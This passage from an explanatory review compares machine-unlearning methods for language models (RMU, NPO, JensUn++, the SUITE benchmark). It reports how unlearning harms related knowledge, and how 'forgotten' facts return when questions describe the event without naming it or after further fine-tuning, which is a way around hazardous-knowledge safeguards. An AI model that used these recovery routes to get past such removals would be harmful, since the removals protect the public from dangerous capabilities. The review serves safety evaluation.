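General tests usually suggest that the damage is contained. At λ = 1, where Tang and Khanna's model often wrote repetitive text about the forgotten authors, none of 13 general measures was more than 0.037 lower than with SimNPO alone. MMLU accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.3%.

This may not last through repeated deletions. In another experiment, Tang and Khanna made a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget four batches of MUSE news articles one after another. Between the first deletion and the fourth, its score on retained news fell by 37% with SimNPO alone and by 3% with λ = 1. At λ = 0.3, the setting that looked best on TOFU, the score fell by 87%. Tang and Khanna recommend low values of λ where readable output matters most, but a developer who expects many deletion requests may not be able to use them.

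General tests also cover too many subjects to detect damage in one of them. After CUT, the model did much worse on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security, but its overall score fell by only 1.5 points. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a 30-point fall in each of two subjects lowers the average by only about one point. A virology student could lose most of the model's help with her course even though the overall score barely changed.

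The pattern also appears outside hazardous subjects. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues used ELM to erase concepts from Gemma, the model kept 89% of its accuracy on MMLU but only 54% on topics similar to the erased concepts. For Harry Potter, these were questions about other fiction such as *The Lord of the Rings*.

Suslik and colleagues traced some of the damage to individual words. They wrote prompts that used the edited tokens in unrelated contexts, then asked a language model to compare the replies before and after erasure. After they erased Valentine's Day from Llama by editing both its embeddings and its inner layers, the model could still describe the scent of a rose. But it wrote about a style of music when asked to define romance, and it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film to watch that evening. Incoherent replies were most common for words closely tied to the erased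 concept. Methods that left the embeddings alone showed the same pattern, so editing the embeddings can't be the whole cause.

### Grading questions by their distance from the topic

WMDP's virology result shows a loss near the hazardous material but not how quickly that loss shrinks as the material becomes less related. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* introduces SUITE, a dataset that measures this for four public topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

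SUITE sorts the questions a model should still answer into 16 tiers. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. The next tiers cover similar shuttles and disasters, and the most distant tiers cover other accidents and space missions. Separate questions share only a word with the topic, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep in the Pacific, or only a sentence pattern, such as one about Usain Bolt's time in the 100 metres.

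The researchers first trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to forget the Challenger disaster using a coarser dataset that was modelled on an earlier benchmark and didn't include tier 0. The original model answered 44% of the tier 0 questions correctly. RMU, GradDiff and JensUn, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, reduced this to zero, while NPO reduced it to 16%. On general knowledge, every method except GradDiff scored between 84% and 88%, compared with 86% for the original model.

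RMU's failure on this dataset bears on both claims about gibberish. The unlearned model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the word in lower case. When a user asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", it repeated "Answer" over and over. Direct questions about the disaster recovered 4% of the facts, but adding questions that described the event without naming it raised that to 80%. When questions supplied the fact and asked for the event, all of the facts were still available. The name triggered the gibberish, which left most of the supposedly forgotten knowledge accessible and also disrupted answers to harmless questions. Training on SUITE's more detailed data didn't solve this for RMU, although it helped the other methods considerably.

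The paper's own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse. JensUn also aimed for a short refusal, but the model often began with "No idea" and continued with nonsense. JensUn++ instead uses a full sentence taken from the original model's replies to questions about things that don't exist, such as "I am unable to verify this information." This sentence is readable, and because it resembles what the model would say about something it had never heard of, it should reveal less about the deletion than gibberish does. JensUn++ gives half of the training weight to the first token, because every later token depends on it. It also trains the model to switch to the refusal partway through an old answer.

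The researchers then trained the Llama model to forget all four topics in sequence, this time using SUITE. A fact counts as still known if the model gives the answer to any wording of any question about it.

| Method | Facts still known | Gibberish replies | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0.4% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 57.2% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 84.1% | 17.3% | 37.2% | 47.0% |
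| NPO | 29% | 25.3% | 24.0% | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| PDU | 33% | 79.6% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 56.4% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 53.0% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0.0% | 38.7% | 40.1% | 54.6% |

(PDU treats unlearning as an optimisation problem with a constraint on how much retained knowledge the model may lose.)

After unlearning with GradDiff, 84% of the model's replies about the forgotten topics were gibberish, but 38% of the facts still came out under some wording of the question. JensUn++ produced no gibberish and left 3% of the facts. In some comparisons, though, more gibberish accompanied more complete forgetting. On a three-billion-parameter Mistral model, GradDiff produced 94% gibberish and left 6% of the facts, while NPO produced 13% gibberish and left 36%. JensUn++ again produced no gibberish and left 3%, so forgetting can be as thorough without it.

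The amount of gibberish is also a poor guide to how far the damage spreads. PDU's replies were mostly gibberish, but it kept nearly all of the model's knowledge in the distant tiers. NPO produced far less gibberish but lost about 12 points there. All the methods lost points in tier 0. JensUn++ lost the least, about five points, but the published percentages suggest that this tier has only about 75 questions, so the loss would be four answers.

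Readable refusals don't guarantee containment either. When JensUn++ used the coarser dataset, its tier 0 score also fell to zero. The training examples probably matter more here than the kind of reply, since nothing in the coarser dataset indicated that the shuttle's earlier flights were still allowed.

SUITE does not show how much knowledge remains behind the refusals. When the model forgot all four topics at once, JensUn++ had the lowest share of known facts after further training, but that training used questions about retained material. Training on text about the forgotten concept is a harder test, and it restored most of what RMU and ELM had removed.

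Applying these results to real hazards would be harder still. The largest model in the study has nine billion parameters, and each topic consists of 25 facts that a person can check. Dangerous biology has no such list, and its tier 0 would include the ordinary virology that CUT damaged, some of which could help an attacker. Before training on that boundary, a developer would have to decide which virology questions the model should still answer. None of these studies graded hazardous knowledge that way, so they don't show how much harmless virology a model would lose, whether or not it produced gibberish.
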